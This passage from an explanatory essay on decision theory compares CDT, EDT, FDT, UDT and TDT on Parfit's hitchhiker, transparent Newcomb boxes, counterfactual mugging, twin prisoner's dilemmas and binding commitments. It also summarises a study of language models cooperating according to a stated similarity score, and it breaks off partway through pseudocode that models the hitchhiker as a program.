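| Driver's accuracy p | Policy of paying | Policy of refusing | Advantage of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −$500,500 | −$500,000 | −$500 |
| 0.51 | −$490,510 | −$510,000 | $19,490 |
| 0.60 | −$400,600 | −$600,000 | $199,400 |
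| 0.90 | −$100,900 | −$900,000 | $799,100 |
| 0.99 | −$10,990 | −$990,000 | $979,010 |
| 1.00 | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | $999,000 |

The threshold is even lower than the 0.5005 that Gardner's readers found for Newcomb's problem. A one-boxer gives up $1,000 whether or not box B is full, but the traveller pays $1,000 only if she gets the lift, so near the threshold her policy costs her about $500 on average.

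Suppose the driver cannot read the traveller at all and gives lifts with some probability r, whatever the traveller's policy is. Payers and refusers then run the same risk of dying in the desert, but payers lose $1,000 × r more on average. An LDT traveller who knows this keeps her money. She pays only when the driver's forecast depends on what she will do, so she is not committed to keeping promises in general.

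A driver's record of correct predictions can be a poor guide to whether paying is the better policy. In a desert where 99 travellers in 100 pay, a kind-hearted driver who expects everyone to pay and rescues everyone she meets will be right 99% of the time, but she rescues those who will refuse as readily as those who will pay. The traveller therefore needs to estimate the probability *a* that the driver takes someone who will pay and the probability *b* that she takes someone who will refuse. Paying is the better policy if (*a* − *b*) × $1,000,000 is more than *a* × $1,000. For a driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy, the comparison is $980,000 against $990. For the kind-hearted driver, it is $0 against $1,000. A traveller who could deceive any driver would also have the same chance of a lift whether or not she was going to pay, so LDT would advise her to promise to pay and then refuse.

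### The same problem with transparent boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the hitchhiker's dilemma to a variant of Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent, which they credit to Gary Drescher. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B only if it predicts that the agent will leave box A's $1,000 behind when she sees both boxes full.

| Parfit's hitchhiker | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|
| The driver forecasts whether the traveller will pay if she reaches the city | The predictor forecasts whether the agent will leave box A if she sees two full boxes |
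| A lift, worth $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 in box B |
| In the city, the traveller can keep $1,000 or hand it over | Facing two full boxes, the agent can take $1,000 or leave it |
| In the desert, the traveller has nothing to gain by either answer | Facing an empty box B, the agent can still take $1,000 from box A |

The last row is the only difference in the payoffs, and it is small.

The predictor has to forecast what the agent would do *if* she saw two full boxes, because some agents make it impossible to forecast what they will actually do. One such agent takes both boxes when box B is full and only box B when it is empty. If the predictor forecasts that she will take one box, it fills box B and she takes both. If it forecasts that she will take both, it leaves box B empty and she takes only box B.

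Some philosophers think the traveller should pay the driver but the agent should take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest two explanations. One is that people focus on the money left behind in the boxes story and on dying in the desert story. The other is moral, since refusing to pay the driver means cheating someone who saved your life. They conclude that intuitions deserve little trust when they depend so much on how a problem is presented.

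A person who pays because she owes the driver her life has a moral reason that doesn't apply to choosing boxes in Newcomb's problem. To test a theory of self-interested choice, we have to assume that the traveller doesn't value keeping her word, as Arbital does explicitly. Paying then seems less obviously right, so the popular intuition that she should pay supports LDT less than it first appears to.

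### What FDT does with the observation

Suppose the agent follows CDT or EDT and can see that box B is full. She rules out every possibility in which it is empty. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,001,000 and taking only box B is worth $1,000,000, so she takes both. A predictor who knows this will usually have left box B empty.

An FDT agent keeps considering every possibility she recognised at the start, even after she sees whether box B is full. Her procedure has one output for a full box and another for an empty one. The predictor's forecast determines what she sees, and therefore which output she acts on. When she sees a full box, she compares possible outputs for "full" by calculating the value of each across all the original possibilities, including those in which she would have seen an empty box.

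If her output for "full" is to leave box A behind, the predictor foresees this with probability 0.99 and she gets $1,000,000. With probability 0.01, it mistakenly leaves box B empty, and she takes the $1,000 from box A. If her output for "full" is to take both boxes, the predictor probably leaves box B empty, and she gets $1,001,000 only when it makes a mistake.

| Output for "full" | Predictor right (0.99) | Predictor wrong (0.01) | Expected utility |
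|---|---|---|---|
| Leave box A | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

These figures assume that she would take the $1,000 if box B were empty. Yudkowsky and Soares let her be unsure of this, with probability q that she would. The totals are then $990,000 + $10 × q for leaving box A and $10,010 + $990 × q for taking both, so leaving box A is better whatever q is. (The paper misprints $10,010 as "$110,00".)

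The traveller calculates in the same way at the cash machine. She still values paying at −$10,990, which includes a 1% chance that the driver leaves an honest traveller to die, although she can see that this did not happen. Soares and Fallenstein explain this behaviour by comparing it to uncertainty about where one is. The agent acts as if she could not tell whether she was really making the observation or was only part of someone's forecast of how she would respond to it.

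She still trusts her eyes. Suppose a passer-by offers her a bet that pays $10 if she is in the city and costs her $1,000 if she is not. The policy "accept if I see the city" wins $10 whenever she uses it, so she accepts. An agent who does not update can still act differently in different circumstances, but she does not discard a possibility when her choice affects what happens in it or how likely it is.

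MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, identify the part of FDT that makes the difference here. Their causal graphs have one variable for the agent's act and another for her decision rule, which in these problems amounts to her policy. The predictor's forecast depends on the decision rule. A CDT agent takes the contents of the box as given and varies her act. An EDT agent also takes the contents as given, so her act gives her no further evidence about the forecast. An FDT agent varies the decision rule without taking the contents as given, so her choice still affects the forecast.

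MacDermott and colleagues conclude that FDT leaves box A behind because it does not condition on the observation, and that a version of CDT with the same feature would also leave it. FDT's unusual notion of dependence on a computation matters against a psychological twin, but it plays no part here. So someone who doubts that we can make sense of logical counterfactuals can still accept the case for paying the driver, if she is willing to evaluate policies from a standpoint before the forecast.

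### When updating leads to a worse policy

Soares and Fallenstein give a general argument for choosing policies. An agent who chooses a policy can always choose the one that updating would have produced, so it does at least as well as an agent who updates first, measured by expected utility before any observations. In most situations both agents do the same thing, but the agent who updates first cannot always behave as the best policy requires.

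A formula shows why they usually agree. Let x stand for an observation and π(x) for the act that policy π assigns to it. In an ordinary problem, the value of a policy is:

EU(π) = Σ P(x) × E(V | x, π(x))

For example, x might be a cloudy or a clear sky, and the act might be taking an umbrella or leaving it at home. The formula assumes that the chance of each observation does not depend on the policy, and that what happens after an observation depends only on the act the policy assigns to it. When both assumptions hold, the agent can find the best policy by choosing the best act for each observation separately, which is what an agent who updates does.

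The hitchhiker problem violates the first assumption. The traveller has a chance p of reaching the city if her policy is to pay and only 1 − p if her policy is to refuse. A traveller whose policy is to refuse seldom reaches the city, even though refusing is the best act for someone already there.

### Paying not to look

Economists generally accept that a fully rational agent should never expect free information to make her worse off, since she can ignore it if it turns out to be useless. Yudkowsky and Soares object that EDT violates this principle.

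Suppose an EDT agent is about to face the transparent boxes, and someone offers her a blindfold before the predictor makes its forecast. Without the blindfold, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, and her expected utility is $11,000. With it, she faces Newcomb's original problem and will take only box B, so her expected utility is $990,000 if the predictor takes the blindfold into account. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,000 to avoid seeing what the boxes contain. A hitchhiker who follows EDT has a similar reason to wish that, before finding out whether the driver had taken her, she could order her bank to pay.

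A blindfold is no use to a CDT agent, who takes both boxes with or without it. An FDT agent has no reason to buy one either. With her eyes open, she could take only box B whatever she saw, and she would do as well as if she were blindfolded. She can do $10 better on average by taking the $1,000 in the 1% of cases where she sees that box B is wrongly empty. Looking could still harm her if the predictor punished people for looking, regardless of what they then did.

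An evidentialist can reply that the principle about free information was meant for cases in which nobody else reacts to how the agent will use what she learns. Here the predictor does react, so the loss comes from its insight into her, and the information alone would have been harmless. This is a fair account of what goes wrong, but she still doesn't get the money. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves tie the argument to the payoffs, saying they would probably recommend blindfolds if agents needed them to end up richer. They object that an EDT agent has to pay for a result that an FDT agent gets for free.

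### Counterfactual mugging

The traveller's policy of paying at least saved her life. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case in which the agent who pays gets nothing in return. A predictor called Omega, which is never wrong and never lies, tells her that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks her for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay on tails.

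Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying just costs her $100.

Omega does not have to be infallible for paying to be the better policy. If it predicts either policy correctly with probability p, paying is worth $5,000 × p − $50 and refusing is worth $5,000 × (1 − p), so paying is better when p is above 0.505. At 99% accuracy, paying is worth $4,900 and refusing is worth $50.

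Here the chance of tails is one half whatever the agent's policy is, but her payoff on heads depends on the act her policy assigns to tails. This violates the second assumption behind the formula for ordinary problems, so choosing the best act for each observation separately can again produce a worse policy.

Nesov rules out the easy reasons for paying. The agent first hears of the game after the coin toss, so she could not have signed a contract beforehand to forfeit $1,000 if she refused Omega. She will never meet Omega again. Nesov also asks readers to assume that the coin lands the same way in practically every branch of a many-worlds universe, so she cannot take comfort in another version of her collecting $10,000.

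According to LessWrong, people's intuitions depend on how the case is described. Yudkowsky has argued that most people say they would pay if Omega is a regular part of the environment and often makes such offers. Nesov points out that the slogan "rational agents should win" could support refusing, since the agent who pays is worse off in the actual world. Yudkowsky's observation is weak support for paying in Nesov's own case, because if Omega keeps coming back, paying now may cause it to reward the agent later, and a CDT agent could pay for that reason.

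A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* proposed a more familiar story. A lottery company comes to your house with the last two tickets for a $10,000 prize, at $100 each. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Should you repay him? Most people would probably say yes. But other readers objected that you have a continuing friendship with Bob and want him to do such favours again. The story also lacks the condition that Bob would have kept the winnings if he had expected you not to repay him.

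A symmetrical version removes the gamble. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. Someone who would pay in both cases gains $9,900 for certain, so she is better off in the actual world than someone who would refuse in both cases and gets nothing. An agent who updates on the coin's result still refuses, because keeping the $100 does not affect what she would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

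*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game that has the same structure as counterfactual mugging, but nobody announces a prediction. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low. She can show it to Bob or hide it, and she wants him to think it is low. Bob is good at working out what Alice would do. Suppose she loses $1 if Bob is sure the card is high, 25 cents if he thinks high and low are equally likely, and nothing if he is sure it is low.

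If Alice has a low card, showing it saves her 25 cents. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws one. Her average loss is then 50 cents, compared with 25 cents if she never shows a card. So when she draws a low card, she has to give up a sure 25 cents to protect a secret she would have only if she had drawn a high one. People face this choice when they decline to answer a harmless question so that their silence will not give them away on another occasion, although in everyday life they usually also have a reputation to protect.

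### Which theories pay the mugger?

A CDT agent refuses to pay Omega because paying cannot cause the coin to have landed heads. An EDT agent refuses because she knows it landed tails, so paying would be evidence only that she will be $100 poorer.

UDT recommends paying, because the agent adopts the policy with an expected value of $4,950 and follows it when the coin lands tails. The 2017 equations for FDT also recommend paying, because an FDT agent who hears Omega's request still assigns heads a probability of one half, so the $10,000 counts toward the expected value of paying.

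LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* describes TDT's answer to that problem as apparently undefined. On the usual reading, a TDT agent pays the driver but refuses Omega. Her arrival in the city depends on her output, so when she supposes that she refuses the driver, she also supposes that she never reached the city. The coin does not depend on her output. Once she has learned that it landed tails, she holds that fixed whatever output she supposes, so paying Omega would only lose her money.

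| Theory | Pays the driver? | Pays Omega after tails? |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | No | No |
| EDT | No | No |
| TDT | Yes | Unclear; no on the usual reading |
| FDT | Yes | Yes |
| UDT | Yes | Yes |

An agent can therefore pay the driver and refuse Omega without inconsistency. The traveller who pays the driver has to accept that she might not have reached the city if her procedure had a different output. An agent who pays Omega also has to give weight to a possibility that she knows is not actual and that none of her choices could have made actual.

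### Which earlier standpoint?

Another objection in the discussion of Nesov's post concerns which probabilities an updateless agent should start with. Imagine a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Let m be the prior probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega. A policy of paying Omega is then worth $4,950 × (1 − m), and refusing is worth $10,000 × m. Paying is better only if m is below about 0.33. If the two predictors are equally likely, refusing is worth $5,000 and paying only $2,475.

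Defenders of paying replied that Omega certainly exists, because the agent is talking to it, while No-mega is only imagined. Their critic answered that an updateless agent cannot use this reply. If she evaluates policies as if she had met neither predictor, she has to take No-mega into account. If she uses everything she now knows, she also knows that the coin landed tails, and she should refuse to pay. The theory recommends paying only if she evaluates policies knowing about Omega's offer but not the result of the toss, and the choice of that standpoint needs a justification.

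One possible answer is that No-mega is far less likely than Omega under any sensible prior. This is easier to defend for the hitchhiker because, as Arbital remarks, the driver's behaviour makes sense as ordinary self-interest. Selfish drivers have a reason to rescue travellers who will pay, but nobody has an obvious reason to rescue only those who won't. Omega's motives are obscure, so it is harder to say why its opposite should be less likely.

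*Embedded Agency* raises a related difficulty. Under UDT, an agent should do what her earlier self would have committed to, which makes sense only if that earlier self could foresee every situation. Real agents think of new possibilities later. A traveller who had never imagined being stranded in a desert has no policy for paying the driver when she reaches the cash machine. She has to work out then what she would have chosen beforehand, and to do that she must decide how much of her current knowledge to assume her earlier self had.

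## When should you cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma?

A player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma has to judge how far the other player's choice depends on her own decision procedure. Unlike the hitchhiker, she learns nothing before she moves, so she doesn't have to decide how much of what she has learned to set aside. The judgment is easiest when the other player is an exact copy of her.

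### Two exact copies

Suppose a player and her twin are in separate rooms and reason in the same way from the same considerations. The payoffs are the same as before, and each cares only about her own money.

The case for defecting is a dominance argument, like the one for two-boxing. The player can't affect what her twin does in the other room, and she gets $1,000 more by defecting whatever the twin does. The twin reasons identically, so both defect and leave with $1,000 each instead of the $1,000,000 each would have gotten if both had cooperated.

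Logical decision theorists accept the arithmetic but object to holding the twin's choice fixed while the player's varies. To imagine winning $1,001,000, she has to suppose that the same reasoning, applied to the same facts, leads her to defect and her twin to cooperate. In Yudkowsky and Soares's account, an FDT agent asks how "this very course of reasoning" should conclude. If it favours cooperation, both twins cooperate and she gets $1,000,000, whereas if it favours defection, both defect and she gets $1,000. She cooperates because she prefers the larger sum, and the twin's welfare plays no part in her decision.

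A causal decision theorist also expects the twins to match, and she predicts she will leave with $1,000. But she thinks the match results from how the twins came to be alike, which she cannot affect now. She thinks that if she cooperated, her twin would still defect and she would get nothing.

The causal decision theorist loses one defence that two-boxers use in Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer can say that one-boxers end up rich because the predictor has set out to reward irrational people. The twin rewards nobody and is only trying to make money by the same reasoning she uses. She has to say instead that two people can each choose rationally and both end up poor, which most economists already take to be the lesson of the prisoner's dilemma.

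### Lewis and Hofstadter

Lewis argued in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem. As a two-boxer, he took this as a reason to defect, but a one-boxer can use the same argument to conclude that she should cooperate. Neal explains that, to cover prisoners who are only roughly alike, Lewis averaged two probabilities: that one prisoner cooperates if the other does, and that one defects if the other does. EDT recommends cooperation when this average is above 0.5005, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem.

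The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter defended cooperation in *Metamagical Themas* (1985), calling his approach "superrationality". He argued that ideal reasoners who face the same problem, and know this about each other, should expect to reach the same answer. Each should therefore choose the answer that is best if everyone chooses it, which in the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate.

The same conclusion follows from LDT for such players, but LDT does not require an agent to assume that her opponent is one of them. If her opponent will cooperate whatever she does, she should defect and collect the extra $1,000.

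### How alike must the players be?

Most opponents reason somewhat like the agent, but not exactly like her. Let r be the probability that the other player's choice depends on the same procedure as the agent's, so that he does whatever she does. Otherwise, his choice is independent of hers, and he cooperates with probability c.

Value of cooperating = $1,000,000 × (r + (1 − r) × c)

Value of defecting = $1,000,000 × (1 − r) × c + $1,000

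The expected value of cooperating minus that of defecting is $1,000,000 × r − $1,000, so cooperation is better when r is above 0.001, whatever c is. The table shows the values when c is one half.

| r | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Advantage of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500,000 | $501,000 | −$1,000 |
| 0.001 | $500,500 | $500,500 | $0 |
| 0.01 | $505,000 | $496,000 | $9,000 |
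| 0.1 | $550,000 | $451,000 | $99,000 |
| 0.5 | $750,000 | $251,000 | $499,000 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 |

The threshold is low because mutual cooperation pays each player far more than mutual defection, while defecting gains a player little if the other's choice is held fixed. If that gain is always g, and each player gets m more when both cooperate than when both defect, the threshold is g / (g + m). Here g is $1,000 and m is $999,000. In a more typical dilemma with payoffs of $3, $2, $1 and $0, g and m are both $1, and cooperation is better only if r is above one half.

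The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the other player will do the opposite of what the agent does. If the probability of this is s, she should cooperate only if r exceeds s by more than 0.001.

Two agents can often make the same choice even when r is 0. Suppose two strangers each cooperate nine times in ten, for unrelated reasons. They will make the same choice 82% of the time, because both cooperate in 81% of cases and both defect in 1%. But neither stranger's choice would be different if the other's procedure had a different output, so r is 0 and each would be $1,000 better off defecting. To find r, an agent has to ask what the other player would have done if her own procedure had given the other answer, which a record of past agreement does not show.

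EDT gives the same answer, provided the agent already knows how often the stranger cooperates. The two theories can give different answers when she does not know how often people like him cooperate, because her own choice is then evidence of how often they do.

### Neal's impersonal Newcomb problem

Neal, a statistician, thinks acting on such clues is a mistake. He introduces an "impersonal" Newcomb problem in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. It estimates what share of some population, such as all adults in Toronto, would take only box B. If the share is above half, it puts $1,000,000 in every participant's box B. Otherwise it leaves every box B empty. Suppose participants know that the share is either 80% or 20%, but not which.

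A participant who thinks these possibilities are equally likely and that she is typical will treat her own choice as evidence of what most people do. If she takes one box, she should think it 80% likely that most people take one box and that her box is full. If she takes both, she should think this only 20% likely. EDT therefore values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000.

One-boxers cannot argue here, as they do in the original problem, that they end up richer. Neal points out that either everyone's box is full or everyone's is empty, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. One-boxers expect to be rich and two-boxers expect to be poor only because each assumes she is typical.

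In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, have each authorised a payment of $1,000,000 to the other. At the last moment, each can replace the payment she authorised with one of $1,000 to herself. They will never meet again, and each cares only about her own money.

Alice may treat her own choice as evidence about Sue's, since similar schooling, for example, may have influenced both. Neal calculates that even a weak correlation can lead EDT to recommend cooperating. Suppose Alice knows as much about embezzlers like herself as if she had watched 100 of them in this situation, half of whom cooperated. Her own choice then counts as one more observation, so she should put the chance that Sue cooperates at about 50.5% if she cooperates herself and 49.5% if she defects. That difference is worth about $9,900 to her, so EDT recommends cooperating and giving up the $1,000.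 It would keep recommending this until she had the equivalent of about 1,000 observations.

Neal thinks Alice should defect. Sue's choice predicts Alice's no better than it predicts the choice of any similar embezzler, such as Mary. Nobody has made a forecast about Alice in particular, so he considers her situation closer to the impersonal problem than to Newcomb's original one. If employers hired pairs of embezzlers at random from this population, cooperators would be $1,000 poorer on average than defectors, since both would be equally likely to have a cooperative partner.

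Cooperators could do better than defectors if the population were divided into groups, some more cooperative than others, and people met only members of their own group. But Alice has no control over which group she belongs to. Neal suspects that people who still feel she should cooperate are making a moral judgement, which is irrelevant because Alice is completely selfish in the story.

He also thinks that uncertainty confuses people. He argues that if Alice knew every cause linking her choice to Sue's, she would see that she should defect, whatever those causes were, so she does not need to know them. The psychologists Shafir and Tversky reported experiments in 1992 in which some people cooperated when they did not know the other player's choice, but would have defected if they had known it, whichever it was. Shafir and Tversky called this "quasi-magical thinking".

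### What logical decision theorists can reply

A logical decision theorist can agree with much of this. If similar schooling merely made both women more inclined to cooperate, Alice's procedure could have had a different output without any change in Sue's choice. Then r is close to 0, and LDT recommends defecting. Alice's statistical reasoning is a problem for EDT, the main target of Neal's argument.

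The disagreement is about people who share a decision procedure. If Alice, Sue and Mary all run the same procedure, its output determines what all three do. Alice then has as much reason to cooperate with Sue as she would if Sue were her only copy, even if nobody has predicted what Alice in particular will do.

Comparing cooperators' winnings with defectors' does not help either. Suppose that 30% of adults in Toronto run the same procedure as a participant in the impersonal problem, and that the other 70% always split evenly. If the procedure outputs "one box", 65% of adults take one box and every box B is full. If it outputs "two boxes", only 35% take one box and every box B is empty. Two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers in both cases, as Neal observes. But people who run the procedure get $1,000,000 each if it outputs "one box" and only $1,000 each if it outputs "two boxes".

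The embezzlers are in the same position. If one in ten runs Alice's procedure and employers form pairs at random, r is 0.1. People who run the procedure get an average of $99,000 more if it outputs "cooperate" than if it outputs "defect". Defectors outside the group still average $1,000 more than the cooperators in it, but Alice's procedure does not determine what those defectors choose.

A causal decision theorist will answer that Alice is choosing only for herself, not for a tenth of the population, and that she gains $1,000 by defecting whatever the others do. Logical decision theorists reply that if she reasons this way, so does everyone else who runs the procedure, and they all lose the benefit of cooperating with one another.

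Neal's argument about knowing every cause relies on the sure-thing principle. If someone would prefer an act on learning that a state of the world holds, and also on learning that it does not, she should prefer the act without knowing. LDT agents can appear to violate this principle. Suppose an experimenter tells one twin that the other has already cooperated. The other twin chose without any such message, so she was answering a different question. Unless she was trying to predict how the informed twin would respond to the message, her choice does not depend on that response, and LDT allows the informed twin to defect. The informed twin may also defect if told that the other defected. But without a message, both twins answer the same question, and LDT recommends cooperation. The principle is unreliable here because the state of the world is the other twin's choice, which depends on the output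 under consideration.

According to Neal, the evidentialist philosopher Arif Ahmed gives a similar answer to a related argument about Newcomb's problem. Ahmed holds that an agent faces different problems before and after she gets the information, so a different act can be rational in each. The causal decision theorist can reply that both answers assume that something besides an act's effects can count in its favour, which she disputes.

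Voting is a harder case because an election resembles a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT agents can form successful voting coalitions. But the dependence between people's decisions can also work against a voter. Neal imagines a selfish voter who supports the liberal candidate and is unusually conscientious. Most other conscientious people support the conservative, and she treats her decision about whether to vote as evidence of theirs. EDT advises her to stay at home, because voting would be evidence of higher turnout for the conservative. Neal finds this reasoning bizarre. LDT avoids it if conscientious people merely have similar temperaments. But if they decide whether to vote by the same procedure, an LDT voter also has to count the opponents who would turn out along with her.

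### Simulations and selfish twins

Neal's exception for predictors who simulate the chooser's thoughts depends on her being unable to tell whether she is the simulation. He gives each possibility a probability of ½. If she is the real person, taking one box loses $1,000. If she is the simulation, "taking" one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box B. By ordinary causal reasoning, one-boxing therefore gains an average of ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

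The calculation assumes that a simulated chooser would want the real one to get the money. Neal thinks she would, since their thoughts are nearly identical and she is never sure which of them she is. He doubts that anyone can coherently care about themselves but not about someone so similar.

Neal's argument does not give selfish twins a reason to cooperate. A twin who can't tell which of the two rooms she is in still knows that defecting would get her $1,000 more in either one. CDT would recommend cooperation if she cared about the other twin's winnings as much as her own, but the game would then no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. If Neal is right that near-copies could hardly fail to care about each other, then the human twins philosophers imagine, who reason identically but are indifferent to each other, may be impossible. LDT's recommendation that selfish twins cooperate does not depend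 on sympathy or on doubt about who they are.

Neal also presents a calculation that he takes to refute the idea that a chooser and her simulations are one person who must always choose alike. In his example, the predictor runs three simulations and follows the majority. If each chooser can randomise independently, the best plan is to take one box with probability 0.99983, which earns eight cents more on average than always taking one box. LDT can accommodate this result, because the procedure the choosers share can output a probability, which each of them then uses to randomise separately. An LDT agent looking for the best shared probability would arrive at the same figure.

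Exact copies of people are probably impossible, because quantum physics rules out duplicating a physical state perfectly. But Neal notes that one can copy an AI program running on a digital computer and give the copy identical inputs. He reaches no verdict on this case, the one in which LDT's conditions clearly hold, because he is unsure whether the right choice for such programs is the same as for a human.

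### Do people meet the conditions?

Two old friends with similar backgrounds may usually make the same choices, but this makes r high only if one friend's choice would have been different had the other's reasoning come out differently. Many people cooperate because they think it is decent, or defect because an economics teacher showed them that defection dominates. Neither group uses the same procedure as a player who considers what her procedure should output. The people whose procedures are closest to hers would work through the same argument, and a stranger is unlikely to be one of them.

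With $1,000,000 at stake, a player should cooperate even if she thinks it only 1% likely that the stranger's choice depends on the same reasoning as hers, because she gains $9,000 on average. But she has no obvious way to tell a probability of 1% from one of 0.01%, at which she should defect. MacAskill's doubt about whether any fact settles which systems run the same algorithm applies here too. In the dilemma with payoffs of $3, $2, $1 and $0, she should cooperate only if the probability of shared reasoning is above one half, which few pairs of strangers could plausibly claim. Less similar players can still cooperate, for instance if they can recognise conditional cooperators, as Gauthier proposed, or if they are programs that can read each other's code.

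People sometimes act as if a forecast depended on their choice when it does not. Shafir and Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice in a Newcomb problem by analysing their earlier answers, and 65% took only one box. As Neal points out, the program did not exist. There was therefore no forecast that could have depended on their choices, and the result is only evidence of how people respond to a story about a predictor. The stakes were also only about a dollar, and the participants probably spent little time on the question.

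### An experiment with language models

Language models are better candidates for twins than people are, since many AI agents run on the same model. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models cooperate more when the prompt describes the other player as similar to them. Nine models played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, giving ten responses for each decision. The prompt included a similarity score from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time.

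| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rose |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rose from 0% to 100%, becoming complete at a score between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaked at 70% when the score was 80%, then fell back to 0% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Stayed at 0% |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every score, with a slow rise |

The models' written reasoning usually appealed to self-interest. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of responses. Some models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice and used it to calculate expected values. Kundu and colleagues' formal model of such reasoning favours cooperation when the similarity is above one half in their version of the dilemma, and above 0.001 with the million-dollar payoffs.

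The researchers also told five of the models where the score supposedly came from. In two conditions, it came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, so it was no evidence of how the other player would choose. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified these scores as noise, yet when the score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Neither EDT nor LDT recommends cooperating because coin tosses happen to match. Kundu and colleagues compare the models' cooperation to a finding that people are more helpful to strangers who share their birthday.

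Kundu and colleagues measure how models choose, but do not claim to show how an ideally rational agent should choose. They note that a causal decision theorist who regards the similarity as mere correlation will defect whatever the score. A logical decision theorist would want to know more than the score. For example, two models that are good at arithmetic will agree on nearly every sum, but this does not mean that if one cooperated, the other would too.

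## How can an agent be built so that its deals bind it?

The stranded traveller would get her lift if she could ensure, while still in the desert, that she will pay in the city. Philosophers call this binding oneself. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, points out that the term "binding" covers two abilities.

### Binding acts and resolve

An agent may be able to bind herself through an extra act that settles what happens later. For example, the traveller might use her phone to irrevocably order her bank to pay the driver on arrival. Alternatively, she may have no such act available, but enough resolve to carry out any plan she makes. She then promises to pay and hands over the money in the city, although she could still keep it.

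Meacham defines binding acts with a decision tree, a diagram in which each choice leads to further choices or to an outcome. A strategy specifies what to choose at every point in the tree. To let the agent bind herself, he adds one binding act for each strategy at every point. Performing a binding act takes her straight to the outcome that its strategy would have led to.

If a CDT agent binds herself in the desert to pay on arrival, she gets the result that payers get, an average loss of $10,990 if the driver is right 99% of the time. If she doesn't, she can expect to refuse to pay in the city, and so lose $990,000 on average. She compares these losses as she would for any other pair of acts, and binds herself.

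Resolve does not help her in the same way. She needs no resolve to carry out a plan that CDT will recommend anyway. But CDT forbids paying once she is in the city, so if she carried out a plan to pay, she would no longer be a CDT agent. Meacham therefore concludes that when philosophers say standard agents do better if they can bind themselves, they must mean binding acts. He adds in a note that someone might describe an iron will as a binding act too, since a firm enough decision leads directly to the plan's outcome, but he leaves that question open.

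In 2004, the philosophers Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne gave an example of the value of binding acts. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. A piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden, which lowers her total by 10. Accepting any one piece adds to her total whatever she does about the others, so under both standard theories she should accept every piece, and she ends up with −9. If she could bind herself to take only the first ten pieces, she would get 0.999 and stay in Eden. The three philosophers hold that such cases show how useful binding is and do not count against standard decision theory. Meacham rejects this defence.

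### Penalties, goals, instructions and policies

The most familiar way to bind an agent is an outside penalty. Suppose the traveller signs a contract to forfeit $5,000 if she fails to pay. A CDT agent will then pay the $1,000 in the city if she thinks it more than 20% likely that someone will enforce the contract. The driver needs to understand the contract but not the traveller's reasoning. However, penalties require a court or someone to hold a deposit, and an outsider must be able to check whether each side has done its part.

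A builder could instead make keeping promises one of the agent's goals. If breaking a promise is as bad for her as losing $5,000, even CDT tells her to pay the driver $1,000. It also tells her to break a promise to pay $10,000, so a driver who asks for that much will leave her behind. The builder can raise the value she places on promises, but then she will sacrifice more of her other goals to keep promises that never did her any good. This goal also doesn't help her in Newcomb's problem or against a psychological twin, because she has promised nothing in those cases.

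A fixed instruction, such as "if you have agreed to a deal and the other side has done its part, do yours", applies no matter how much the agent would gain by breaking the deal. The other side can also check it easily. But the builder has to specify what counts as a deal, and whether the instruction covers mistakes, fraud and deals made under threat.

An agent that selects policies needs no special rule about promises. If a driver can predict with 99% accuracy whether a hitchhiker will pay, a hitchhiker who selects policies would honour any agreed price up to about $989,900, because the lift is worth so much to her. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* gives a similar example of an imaginary organisation whose public code never gives in to blackmail. The refusal follows from the general way the code evaluates decisions, rather than from an added rule about blackmail.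 Arbital suggests that such an agent could gain a reputation for following one systematic theory, instead of many separate reputations for being usefully irrational.

A builder who follows CDT can have good reason to build an agent that does not. Soares and Fallenstein make this point about a blackmail case, and it also holds in the desert case. If the builder finishes before the driver makes her forecast, the design causally affects the forecast, so CDT recommends binding the agent to pay by building it that way.

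### The hitchhiker as a program

Suppose the traveller is a program and the driver can run its code to find out what it would do in the city. Two short functions describe the story. The input `agent` stands for the traveller's decision procedure.

```
driver(agent):
    if agent("in the city") is "pay", take her
    otherwise, leave her

outcome(agent):
    if driver(agent) leaves her, the result is −$1,000,000
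    if driver(agent) takes her:
        if agent("in the city") is "pay", the result is −$1,000
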